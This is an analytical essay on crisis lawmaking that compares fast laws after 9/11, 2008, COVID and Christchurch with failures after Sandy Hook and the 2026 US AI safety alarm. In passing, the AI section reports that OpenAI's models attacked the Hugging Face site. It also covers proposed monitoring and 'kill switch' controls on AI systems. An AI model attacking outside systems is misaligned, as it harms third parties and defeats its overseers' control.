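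On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and killed 51 people. The next day, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern promised to change the gun laws. On 21 March her government used an existing power to immediately restrict sales of many semi-automatic weapons, and announced that a ban would follow. It introduced the bill on 1 April. A parliamentary committee gave the public about two days to comment and received some 13,000 submissions. Parliament passed the ban on 10 April by 119 votes to 1, 26 days after the attack.

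Both countries were horrified, both leaders wanted a new law, and events set no fixed deadline in either case. But the legislatures differed a great deal. New Zealand has a single chamber that passes bills by simple majority, and the main opposition party supported the ban. In Washington, 54 per cent of the Senate vote was not enough, and even 60 votes would only have sent the proposal to a House with a Republican majority.

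The proposals also differed in how well they matched the crime. The Christchurch gunman had bought his weapons legally, and New Zealand banned weapons of that kind. The Sandy Hook gunman used guns his mother had bought legally, so wider background checks would probably not have stopped him, as opponents pointed out. Supporters of the checks were also less likely than committed gun owners to decide their vote on this one issue, so the 90 per cent support in the polls put less pressure on senators than it seemed to.

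The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the cause. A later American case under the same Senate rules helps a little. In 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a gun safety law that Joe Biden signed 32 days after the second attack. The law was narrower than the 2013 proposal and included closer checks on buyers under 21 and money for state programmes. The 60-vote rule therefore doesn't prevent every gun law after a shooting, but it limits them to measures that some of the minority will accept.

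### Votes after environmental disasters

The economist Matthew Kahn looked for a more systematic answer in *Environmental Disasters as Risk Regulation Catalysts?* (2007). He examined how members of Congress voted on bills connected with five well-known disasters: the toxic waste at Love Canal, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

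On average, members were less likely to take the pro-environment side on these bills than on other environmental bills, but liberal members from the Northeast became more likely to support them. So the disasters seem to have brought new bills to a vote without winning over most members.

The bills connected with disasters may have proposed bigger changes than ordinary environmental bills. If so, lower support for them would not mean that the disasters themselves reduced support. The sample is also small, with only five disasters, all of them famous.

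### The AI alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the AI industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, endorsed the call within hours.

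These were warnings about future harm, and no new disaster had prompted them. The nearest thing to a focusing event was the attack by OpenAI's models on the software-sharing site Hugging Face, but the company had disclosed it seven weeks before Coxon resigned.

Congress had no shortage of proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described several bills that had support from both parties:

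- The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks. It would also override some state AI laws, which many Democrats disliked.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

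Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on another bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but had not published it. None of these bills had enough support to advance.

Some members of Congress thought it was time to act. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

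The people who controlled the timetable did not want a law. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" on 14 September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson had already rejected an emergency session, and on 15 September he told reporters that the companies could "self-police". Several senators said their Republican colleagues did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

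On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried the fastest route by asking for unanimous consent to advance his bill, which would require AI developers to build a "kill switch" that they would control themselves. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. No senator objected in September 2001, when any one of them could have stopped the force authorisation in the same way.

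Kennedy had not expected much from the other proposals. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November election, and probably also in the "lame duck" session, the few weeks when the old Congress meets after the vote. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the parties had not agreed on a text, so his committee could not vote on one before the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill by then.

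Trump's opposition gave Republicans a strong reason to hold back, but it may not fully explain the failure, because an earlier effort also failed under a president who wanted Congress to act. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, organised nine closed meetings between senators and guests who included technology executives. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that the meetings led to a report that mostly recommended new funding, while bills on deceptive election material and high-risk AI systems stalled. They argue that the secrecy was partly to blame, because the public never learned why the bills mattered. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg are not neutral, since they had objected to closed meetings from the start, but both they and Schumer describe a Congress that could not agree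 even when the president wanted it to act.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, 21 days after Coxon resigned, Trump and executives of six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text fills one page. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, each company agreed to four layers of control:

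1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees this work and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", much as Johnson had two weeks earlier. The text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law, but sets no date. Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

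An agreement of this kind needs no hearings or votes in Congress, so the White House could produce it as quickly as Congress has passed some crisis laws, but it cannot force a company to keep its promise. Members of Congress who did not want to legislate could point to the accord as a response. That may have eased the pressure on them, but it did not cause the breakdown in the Senate, where talks had already stalled.

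On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy. They have 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Some of these voters may have been thinking about data centres' effect on electricity prices rather than about AI.

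The result gave Democrats a reason to wait. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), a reporter who covers the subject said Democrats could push for stronger safeguards in the new Congress instead of accepting a compromise in the old one. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a tougher FRONTIER Act that would let states keep their own stricter laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, so the bill may lose its Republican co-author. The kill switch bill was still in committee in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that its Democratic sponsor wanted it passed before the old Congress ended.

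Democrats also disagree about who should write an AI law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a special committee because AI now falls under many different committees. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that several future committee chairs were cool towards the idea or noncommittal. Some in the House were lobbying against a similar panel there to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December. He has promised an ambitious AI agenda for January but has not said whether he supports a special committee.

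The new majorities are too small to act alone. Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they need for most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The National Law Review expects hearings and narrower measures first, and says a comprehensive law may stay out of reach unless there is a major AI incident.

#### What the same Congress did pass

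A short calendar does not explain why the AI safety bills failed to advance after the election, because the lame-duck Congress could still legislate. On 1 December the House voted 249 to 176 for a bill that senators had introduced only in September. It would speed up permits for energy projects and make large data centres pay more of the cost of supplying them with power. Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) reported that the bill would go next to Trump, who welcomed it.

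Limits on exports of AI chips also moved forward. In 2025 Congress had dropped a proposal to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. At the end of October 2026 a scandal broke over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a customer suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged in closed-door testimony that some chips had ended up there, according to a Democrat who was present. The chief executive maintained that the company had obeyed the law.

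Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* adds that Republicans had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. Congress had not yet agreed the final text at the start of December, so this window could still close without a law.

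The chip proposals and the safety bills faced the same president and Congress within three months of each other. Supporters of chip controls had older bills to revise, a larger bill to attach them to, and the backing of both parties' leaders. The safety bills also had sponsors from both parties, but the Speaker did not want them. This is a better comparison than New Zealand and the United States, although chip exports also involve rivalry with China, on which the parties agree more easily. Johnson had used fear of losing to China as an argument against regulation in September, but the same fear was a reason to support chip controls.

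### The selection problem

Most examples of crisis laws come from people who already know that a law passed. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, writes that the two parties most commonly work together in crises. As evidence he lists laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety that passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic began and a crowd attacked the Capitol. The list leaves out bills that failed in those years. The infrastructure law also came ten months after the Capitol attack, and the semiconductor law later still, so it isn't clear that a crisis sped up either.

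As a made-up example, suppose 10 of 100 crises lead to fast laws, and historians write about all 10 but only 2 of the other 90. Their readers would find fast laws in 10 of 12 crises and conclude that crises usually produce them, when the true rate is one in ten.

The same habit can mislead us about causes. Suppose the president's approval jumped in 9 of the 10 shocks that led to a law and in 81 of the 90 that did not. A law then followed 9 of the 90 shocks with a rally and 1 of the 10 without one. Both rates are 10 per cent, so the rally made no difference, though it would seem very important to someone who looked only at the successes.

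Adding a few famous failures does not solve the problem. This section includes Sandy Hook and the AI alarm because nothing passed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often shocks lead to nothing. A fair test would start with a list of shocks drawn up without looking at what followed. Such a list is hard to make, because people are more likely to remember a shock as a crisis if the government responded with a major law.

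### Which conditions seem necessary?

The table compares five of the fast laws with the two failures. The times run from the shock to the day the bill was signed or voted down. For the AI bills, the starting date is Coxon's resignation.

| Measure | Deadline set by events | Executive's position | Did anyone able to block it hold out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force authorisation, 2001 | No fixed date | Wanted it | No | Law in 7 days |
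| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | No fixed date | Wanted it | No | Law in 45 days |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Falling markets | Wanted it | A House majority, for four days | Law in 18 days |
| CARES Act, 2020 | Spreading infections, closing businesses | Wanted it | Senate Democrats, for about three days | Law in 16 days |
| New Zealand firearms ban, 2019 | No fixed date | Wanted it | No | Law in 27 days |
| US background checks, 2013 | No fixed date | Wanted them | Yes, 45 senators | Rejected after 124 days |
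| US AI safety bills, 2026 | No fixed date | Opposed them | Yes, including the Speaker | No law after 84 days |

In all five successful cases, the executive wanted the law, and everyone able to block it either agreed or soon gave way. These two conditions are the best candidates for necessary conditions. A deadline seems to help, but three of the five laws passed without a fixed one. A large rally does not seem necessary, since it was missing in 2008 and 2020.

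The executive's support was not enough in 2013. It may not be strictly necessary, since Congress can override a veto, as it did in 1973 after Richard Nixon vetoed the War Powers Resolution. But an override requires two-thirds of both chambers, and Congress had argued about the resolution for months.

The condition about blocking is almost true by definition, because a bill that nobody stops will pass. It is still useful, because analysts can list in advance who could block a bill and ask what each of them wants. In September 2026 that list included Johnson, Trump and any group of 41 senators. An actor with an AI advantage that could draft a bill in an hour would have gained little, because Congress already had several bills and lacked leaders who wanted to pass one.

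There are only seven cases, six of them American, and the judgements in the table are open to dispute. For example, officials feared another attack in September 2001, which could count as a deadline. The cases are enough to show that neither a shock nor a popular leader is sufficient for a fast law, but we can't tell from them how likely the next shock is to open a window.

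## Who shapes a law written in days?

When leaders decide to legislate within days, few people have time to write anything new. Whoever already has a draft, or controls the changes to it, can then shape the law far more than in ordinary times. Having a finished draft doesn't guarantee that it becomes law. In September 2026 Congress had several AI safety bills to choose from and passed none of them.

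The economist Milton Friedman described the first advantage in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like himself should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them alive until politicians needed them. Friedman had in mind broad ideas that might wait decades. Legislation allows a stricter test of his claim, because one can compare a crisis law with earlier drafts.

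### Drafts that existed before the crisis

Timothy Flanigan, a White House lawyer, wrote the administration's hurried draft of the 2001 force authorisation. He began by copying the 1991 authorisation for the Gulf War, according to the journalist Gregory Johnsen.

#### The PATRIOT Act

The surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act had a longer history. On 13 September 2001 the Senate attached a package called the Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill. According to Wong (2005), in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, the Senate debated the package for about 30 minutes, and only Patrick Leahy dissented, because he wanted more time to study the text. Two of the sponsors, Jon Kyl and Dianne Feinstein, had taken much of the package from a bill that the Senate passed in November 2000 and the House never took up.

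The package included changes that the Justice Department had wanted for some time. A 1986 law let investigators record the numbers a telephone dialled on much weaker grounds than a wiretap requires. In 2000 the Clinton administration proposed extending this law to the internet and making one court's order valid across the country, but Congress did not pass the proposal. The PATRIOT Act made both changes but left out the 2000 proposal's requirement that judges check the facts behind each request.

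Roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, have a similar history. Congress had allowed them in criminal cases since 1986. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the Justice Department asked for looser rules, but Congress left them out of the antiterrorism law it passed the following year. The PATRIOT Act extended roving wiretaps to foreign intelligence investigations. It also allowed wiretaps in computer fraud cases, a power prosecutors wanted for ordinary crime. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* lists these separately from wiretaps in terrorism cases.

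Civil liberties lawyers traced other provisions back further. Global Issues' *The USA PATRIOT Act Was Planned Before 9/11* summarises research by James Dempsey and David Cole, who found that the Reagan administration had first proposed some of the most troubling ones. Congress rejected them on constitutional grounds, then rejected similar proposals from the first Bush administration. Some of the old proposals, however, had failed because Congress ran out of time or could not agree on details, and both parties had supported updating telephone law for the internet. According to a law professor's letter in History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), many observers saw the whole Act as a collection of extreme proposals that Congress had repeatedly turned down, which overstates the case.

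The way the Act was written also favoured people who had worked on the subject before. An essay in Boston Review pointed out that much of the text inserts or deletes a few words in older statutes, often without printing the resulting sentence. Lawyers who had drafted the earlier proposals knew what those changes would do, but a legislator with a day to read the bill would have had to consult dozens of other laws to find out.

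#### The bank rescue

Phillip Swagel, the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy in 2008, described the origins of the bank rescue in a 2009 paper for the Brookings Institution. In April 2008, a month after the rescue of Bear Stearns, he and Neel Kashkari, an adviser to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, wrote a memo of about ten pages called the "Break the Glass" plan. It mainly proposed that the Treasury buy $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks through auctions. It also set out alternatives, such as insuring the assets or buying shares in the banks.

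Paulson discussed the plan with Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, but did not take it to Congress. Officials saw no chance of getting the money until the danger was obvious to everyone. In September they asked Congress for $700 billion, more than the plan had called for, but kept its central idea of buying mortgage assets.

The memo was a plan rather than a bill, and it left hard questions open, above all how to price assets that nobody was trading. On 14 October, before buying any of these assets, the Treasury announced that it would buy $250 billion of bank shares. A month later it dropped the asset purchases. The April memo had included buying shares as an alternative, so the preparation was useful even though the main proposal failed.

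#### The Coronavirus Act

In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. One lesson was that ministers should consider emergency changes to the law to help public services cope. Witnesses later told the Covid-19 public inquiry that officials spent part of the next three years drafting a Pandemic Influenza Bill, then turned it into the Coronavirus Bill in early 2020. Without that draft, the government could hardly have introduced such a long bill so quickly.

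The planners had assumed that influenza would spread whatever the government did. Their draft therefore dealt mainly with staff shortages and large numbers of deaths, and included little to help a government stop people from meeting. Some of its provisions turned out to be unnecessary. For example, one would have let a single doctor, instead of two, recommend detaining a person for mental illness, but ministers never activated it in England.

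Other parts of the Act led to mistakes. It gave police powers over people who might be infectious, but officers used them against people who had only broken lockdown rules. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the charges under the Act from its first year and found that all of them had been brought wrongly. The bill as introduced also lacked protection for tenants facing eviction, which the government had to add in the Commons.

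#### How far Friedman was right

These histories support Friedman's claim, but it is easy to find a precursor for almost any law, and the histories leave out the drafts that nobody used. They also show that a ready draft can be a poor fit for the crisis. The British government had prepared for the wrong disease, and within weeks the Treasury abandoned the main proposal it had prepared.

Negotiators can also invent a provision under pressure. In March 2020 Senate Republicans proposed a $500 billion fund from which the Treasury could lend to companies, and Democrats attacked it as a "slush fund". In the final CARES Act, Congress reserved $454 billion of the money to absorb losses on lending programmes that the Federal Reserve would run. The Treasury had backed Federal Reserve lending this way after 2008, on a smaller scale, but Congress had never set aside money for that purpose alone. Nobody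 had this provision ready at the start, and it emerged because the two parties did not trust the original proposal.

### What executives asked for and what they got

A prepared text gives its owner a starting position. The table compares that position with the result for three American laws and the British Terrorism Act 2006, which Parliament passed after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London on 7 July 2005.

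| Law | What the executive asked for | What the legislature enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, 2001 | Force against those behind the attacks, and power to deter any future "terrorism or aggression" | Force only against those behind the attacks and those who harboured them |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Detention of non-citizens on national security grounds, with no time limit and no court review | Seven days to bring charges, with court review |
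| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, 2008 | $700 billion for mortgage-related assets, with no court review | $700 billion in stages for almost any financial asset, with limited court review, audits and regular reports |
| Terrorism Act, 2006 | Up to 90 days' detention of terrorism suspects without charge (previously 14) | Up to 28 days |

The cut to the force authorisation mattered most. Vermeule quotes an analysis by David Abramowitz, who thought that if the word "aggression" had stayed in the text, the president might never again have had to ask Congress before using force against terrorism. Legislators of both parties were protecting Congress's power rather than civil liberties. They also refused to give the president a standing power to spend whatever he thought necessary to fight terrorism. Minutes before the Senate voted, the White House asked to add the words "in the United States",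 which would have expressly allowed military force at home. Senate leaders refused.

Congress was more generous with money. President Bush asked for $20 billion in emergency funds, and Congress approved $40 billion on the same day as the force authorisation, partly because New York's senators had asked for another $20 billion for their state. Legislators were willing to exceed the president's request as long as they set the amount.

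Congress limited the PATRIOT Act's new detention power to seven days, but the limit applied only to detention without charge. The government could hold a person for longer once it had begun criminal or deportation proceedings, and it could detain some people it was unable to deport for renewable periods of six months. Officials could also rely on powers older than the Act. On 17 September 2001 the Justice Department had changed its own regulations so that in an emergency it could hold non-citizens without charge for an additional "reasonable period". Its inspector general later counted 762 people detained on immigration charges in connection with the investigation of the attacks.

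In the bank rescue, Congress widened the Treasury's power and tried to supervise its use. The original draft covered only mortgage-related assets. The final Act, Posner and Vermeule note in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, let the Treasury buy almost any financial instrument, including shares, if it thought this would help stabilise the markets. The Treasury later used this broad wording to rescue carmakers, after Congress had failed to pass a separate bill for them.

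Congress also required audits and reports every 60 days, but the supervisors had no power to stop a purchase. The Act allowed people to challenge the Treasury's decisions in court but barred judges from issuing injunctions against many of them. Posner and Vermeule suggest that this contradiction was either deliberate or a result of haste. The final Act was far longer than the three-page draft but gave the Treasury no less power.

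### Does a legislature have a choice?

Posner and Vermeule argue that legislatures have little choice but to delegate in a serious crisis. They borrow the argument from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist of the 1920s and 1930s who was hostile to parliamentary democracy and later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt held that legislatures "come too late". Before a crisis, nobody knows who will gain or lose from an emergency law, so no group of legislators has a strong reason to push one through a crowded agenda. Once the crisis begins, a legislature with hundreds of members and complex procedures cannot manage events that change by the day.

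Officials therefore act first, under whatever old statutes they can find. The 1930s law used for the AIG rescue authorised only loans, but the government also received 79.9 per cent of the company's shares, which made the deal look more like a purchase. The executive then asks Congress for a new law. In Posner and Vermeule's summary, it asks to take three steps forward, and Congress pushes back a little and allows two.

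They contrast this with what they call the Madisonian view, after James Madison, an author of the American constitution. On that view, Congress should deliberate even in an emergency, and the Senate should moderate heated proposals. If the executive has to act at once, it should do so only until Congress can meet.

#### Urgency as a bargaining tool

Vermeule had argued a year earlier that urgency puts pressure on the executive as well as the legislature, and that the side in the greater hurry has to concede more. He was replying to critics of emergency laws, who usually assume that urgency weakens the legislature.

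He used a standard model of bargaining in which two sides take turns making offers and a deal loses value with each round of delay. Let E be the fraction of a deal's value that the executive keeps after one more round of delay, and L the fraction that the legislature keeps. If the executive makes the first offer, it gets a share of (1 − L) / (1 − E × L).

Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 20 per cent for the executive and 10 per cent for the legislature. Then E is 0.8, L is 0.9, and the executive gets 36 per cent of what is at stake. If the figures are reversed, so that the legislature is in the greater hurry, the executive gets 71 per cent. Both sides are in a hurry in both examples, so we cannot infer who won from the speed of a deal.

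Vermeule argues that the executive may be more impatient than legislators, partly because the public expects a president to lead and will blame him for the next attack, while hundreds of legislators share the blame for holding up a bill. During the final talks on the PATRIOT Act, Flanigan objected strongly to the sunset clause. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, asked him whether the president would veto the bill over it. Flanigan had to say no, and the clause stayed in.

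Urgency also energised civil libertarians. Within days of the attacks, more than 150 organisations and 300 law professors signed a statement defending civil liberties. Vermeule thinks such groups may have panicked about government abuse just as others panicked about terrorism. He does not claim that the two effects cancelled out.

#### The drafts as a test

The two arguments are compatible despite their different emphases, and Vermeule is an author of both. Posner and Vermeule say power will move to the executive, while Vermeule says nobody can predict how much. All four laws in the table left the executive with more power than before, and all but the 2008 law left it with less than it requested.

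That pattern proves little, because almost any outcome short of a flat refusal would fit it. "Two steps out of three" also overstates what Tony Blair's government got. It wanted to add 76 days to the limit on detention, and Parliament added 14, less than a fifth. The cases don't support the strong claim that a legislature has no real choice either. The House of Commons rejected the 90-day limit, and the House of Representatives rejected the first bank rescue.

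Vermeule's evidence has a different weakness. An executive that expects to bargain may ask for more than it wants and then concede only the excess. Paulson, for example, later wrote that the Treasury had deliberately kept its draft short to leave Congress room to fill it in. Vermeule recognises this problem and looks for signs of what executives really wanted. Some of these signs are good. Blair refused every compromise on the 90 days and lost the vote, with 49 members of his own party against him, so he probably did want the full 90. The White House's last-minute request for military powers at home does not look like a bargaining position either, because there was no time left to bargain.

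It is less clear that urgency produced the concessions. The vote on the 90 days came four months after the London bombings, when, by Vermeule's account, the parties were openly fighting again. Ordinary party rebellion is enough to explain the defeat. For comparison, he notes that the Bush administration got nearly everything it proposed in a 2006 law on military trials, which Congress passed outside an emergency, but he adds that the administration may have asked for less that time.

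Hungary's experience in 2020 suggests that urgency lets opponents win concessions only if the executive needs something from them. The opposition refused to waive the normal timetable, which delayed the emergency powers bill by a week. But it didn't win an end date for the powers, because Viktor Orbán's government already had the votes to pass the bill on its own.

### Additions that had little to do with the crisis

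Legislators attach unrelated proposals to emergency bills because those bills are almost certain to pass. *Patterns of Lawmaking*, a dissertation on 11,584 laws that Congress passed over more than four decades, finds that crisis laws moved faster and were longer than others. It calls many of them "Christmas tree laws", because legislators hang their own projects on them while showing voters that they are dealing with the crisis. Length is an imperfect sign of unrelated additions, since audit rules and other safeguards also take up pages.

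The 2008 bank rescue law, for example, included tax breaks and required many health insurance plans to cover mental illness on the same terms as physical illness, which campaigners had wanted for more than a decade. It also exempted children's wooden practice arrows from a tax that hurt a small manufacturer in Oregon.

The need to win over marginal opponents, which Posner and Vermeule give as the reason for the Senate's additions, cannot explain all of them. Ron Wyden, one of the two Oregon senators behind the arrow exemption, voted against the rescue. Much of the tax package came from a bill that the Senate had passed 93 to 2 on 23 September but that had stalled in a dispute with the House. Its supporters had a finished text and needed to attach it to a bill that the House could not easily refuse. The CARES Act likewise contained new rules for approving sunscreens and other non-prescription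 drugs, and the Senate had passed a version of those rules three months earlier.

#### Can interest groups keep up?

*Patterns of Lawmaking* concludes that most interest groups can only react during a crisis, because Congress writes too much law too quickly for them to follow. Some coalitions still secure benefits. Officials do better than outside groups, since they help design the law and later interpret it and carry it out.

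On 21 September 2001, ten days after the attacks, Congress agreed a rescue for the airlines, with $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The airlines were few and well organised, and they could point out that the government had grounded their planes. But a proposal to help aviation workers who had lost their jobs failed in the Senate three weeks later.

Banks did less well. In 2000 a House committee voted 33 to 1 for a Clinton administration bill that would have let the Treasury order special checks on foreign banks it suspected of money laundering. Bankers and Phil Gramm, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, opposed the bill, and it did not become law. The PATRIOT Act gave the Treasury very similar powers. The attacks may not fully explain this change, because Democrats had taken control of the Senate in June 2001 and Gramm was no longer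 the chairman.

The finding about interest groups also depends on when one measures their influence. The campaigners for mental health coverage could hardly have won it in the four days between the House's rejection of the rescue and its final vote. They had done the work years before, which a study of lobbying during the crisis alone would miss. A fast process does the most harm to groups that have nothing prepared.

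### Which assets mattered

A ready text mattered most in the first days, when it determined what everyone else argued about, and a small group could write one. According to Wong, the attorney general's staff wrote the administration's antiterrorism proposals alone and deliberately bypassed the usual review by the White House budget office, so other departments had no chance to comment. But Leahy also had a draft, and Vermeule describes the final Act as a combination of Leahy's bill, the bipartisan House bill and the administration's provisions.

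Whoever controlled the agenda decided which changes the legislature considered. Wong reports that on 11 October 2001 the Senate's leaders in both parties made it known that they did not want the antiterrorism bill changed. Russell Feingold was the only senator who got to offer amendments. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Bush and Congress converge on antiterrorist legislation*, one would have required officials to make sure that the target of a roving wiretap was using the phone or computer they were tapping, and another would have preserved existing protection for medical and educational records. All of the amendments failed after Daschle asked senators to reject them because they would delay the bill, saying that his argument was about procedure rather than substance.

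The effect of credibility is harder to separate from the other factors. Posner and Vermeule note that after 2001 the Bush administration claimed constitutional power to ignore some statutes, while in 2008 it asked Congress for authority and accepted Congress's terms. They attribute the difference to the administration's loss of popularity and trust, and to a rescue that seemed to take money from taxpayers and give it to bankers. This explains why the votes were so much harder to win in 2008, but not what the laws said, because Congress cut the powers that a very popular president requested in 2001 and enlarged those that an unpopular one requested in 2008.

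Trust between individuals could matter as much as approval ratings. Wong found that James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had a provision removed from the administration's draft because he felt Attorney General John Ashcroft had not cooperated with him. In Britain, opponents accused Home Secretary Charles Clarke of playing party politics with terrorism after he promised compromise proposals on detention and then did not produce them.

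How much anyone could shape these laws depended on the votes in the legislature. The House Judiciary Committee had a Republican majority, but its members refused to work on the administration's first draft until it changed. The sunset clause came from Dick Armey, the Republican leader of the House, and survived although the Republican president opposed it. The president could ignore the American Civil Liberties Union, but he needed the votes of Armey's members to pass a bill. Boris Johnson had a majority of 80 when he brought in the Coronavirus Bill, and his opponents got little more than a review every six months.

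## Could AI help an actor foresee a crisis window and use it?

The people who shaped the crisis laws of 2001, 2008 and 2020 had a draft ready, controlled the timetable or held votes that others needed. An actor with an AI advantage could try to improve its position by forecasting and preparing for a shock, and then by drafting, arguing and counting votes faster than its rivals once the window opened. There is better evidence about forecasting than about these later tasks, because tournaments have scored AI forecasts against human ones since 2024.

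### How well does AI forecast?

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI bots answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters, called Pros, without seeing the Pros' answers. In spring 2026, both groups answered the same 99 questions, on subjects including elections, geopolitics and business. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

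Metaculus combines the best ten bots into one team and the Pros into another, then compares the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means they did equally well. The scale is logarithmic. At −20, the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did, and at −1 about 1 per cent lower. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

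| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the spring tournament, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). In summer, only four did. But the bots vary widely in quality. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so an actor would need one of the few strong systems to forecast at this level.

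On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres. An actor watching for a policy window would want good forecasts of this kind. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

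#### The dispute over ForecastBench

A third comparison uses "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on the institute's own test. The test takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others from prediction platforms, several of which are markets where people bet on events. The best system, Cassi AI's, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which depend more on judgement about one-off events.

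Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the humans in this comparison had stopped competing. The institute collected their forecasts in 2024, when they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, and has since used statistics to estimate their current level. Good Judgment's forecasters normally work in teams, which do better than people working alone. The institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

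Good Judgment has a commercial reason to doubt AI forecasters. Part of its case was the Pros' "large margin" over the bots on Metaculus, but the spring results, published in September, showed that the margin had almost gone.

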